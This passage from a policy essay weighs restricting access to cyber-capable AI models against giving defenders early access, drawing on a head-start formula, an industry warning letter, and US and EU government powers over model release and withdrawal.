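These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed. Lasting restriction came out best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and 32.3% with a wider one. The model also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders. It is most useful for showing that which choice is best depends on things nobody has measured, such as how long attackers need to find a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

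Speed of repair seems to matter more than the length of the restriction. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish their protection, λ the rate at which attackers obtain an equal model, and τ the length of the head start in years. If both rates stay constant, Commey shows that the chance of the defenders finishing before the attackers get a model and before the head start ends is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

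In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). A five-month head start works 55% of the time. Extending it to a year raises the figure to 70%, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 77%. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even an endless head start works only 11% of the time.

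The August letter makes the same point without the mathematics. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard among the signatories. They wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and asked every organisation to treat security as an urgent priority. They also asked AI companies to give defenders access, money, training and hands-on help. But Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

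Restriction can therefore be useful. The June order is a poor test of it because the order came after the public release and cut off defenders along with everyone else. Glasswing gave defenders a model that most attackers didn't have, and software makers used it to fix real flaws. But if a restriction continues long after an equally capable open model appears, it mostly keeps defenders from using the restricted model. The case for restricting a model is strongest in the first months after a big improvement and weakens each month that the flaws remain unfixed.

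The Stimson Center raises a different objection, that restriction concentrates power over AI. A short lag doesn't solve this, because the same few companies still decide who gets each new model first. It would help if they published their criteria for choosing partners and had outsiders hear appeals.

### What governments can do that a developer can't

A developer controls only its own models, while a government can set rules for every developer in its territory. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a June 2026 executive order set up a standing process for the US government to review the most advanced models before release. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) note in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the riskiest general-purpose models, test them and restrict their availability.

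Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting models is necessary but not enough, because hacking ability also depends on the software around the model. They want whoever builds that software to be required to assess what the whole system can do. European law assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but does not clearly cover someone who builds powerful software around another company's model. The proposed requirement would reach a company like Qihoo 360 if it sold its system in Europe, but not a criminal who built a similar system at home.

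Governments can also force a model's withdrawal, as the United States did in June. The French president responded that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments publish their criteria in advance and keep access open for allied security agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency responders. They also warn that unreliable access drives even allies to build alternatives. Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system partly because the United States could deny others access to GPS.

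None of these powers can recall an open model. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) gives the example of an AI app that Italy banned within 72 hours, while anyone could still download the model's weights. Copies spread across websites and file-sharing networks in many countries, and no government controls them all. Chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Only an agreement with China could do that, and a company can't negotiate one.

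Governments have more direct power over attackers and defence. They can arrest or sanction hackers and warn companies about spy operations. The August letter asks them to "impose costs on attackers" and to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money. Governments can also help sort the many newly found flaws. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house run with industry that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the people who need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed. Those figures would show whether the clearing house was helping defenders use the time that restriction gives them.
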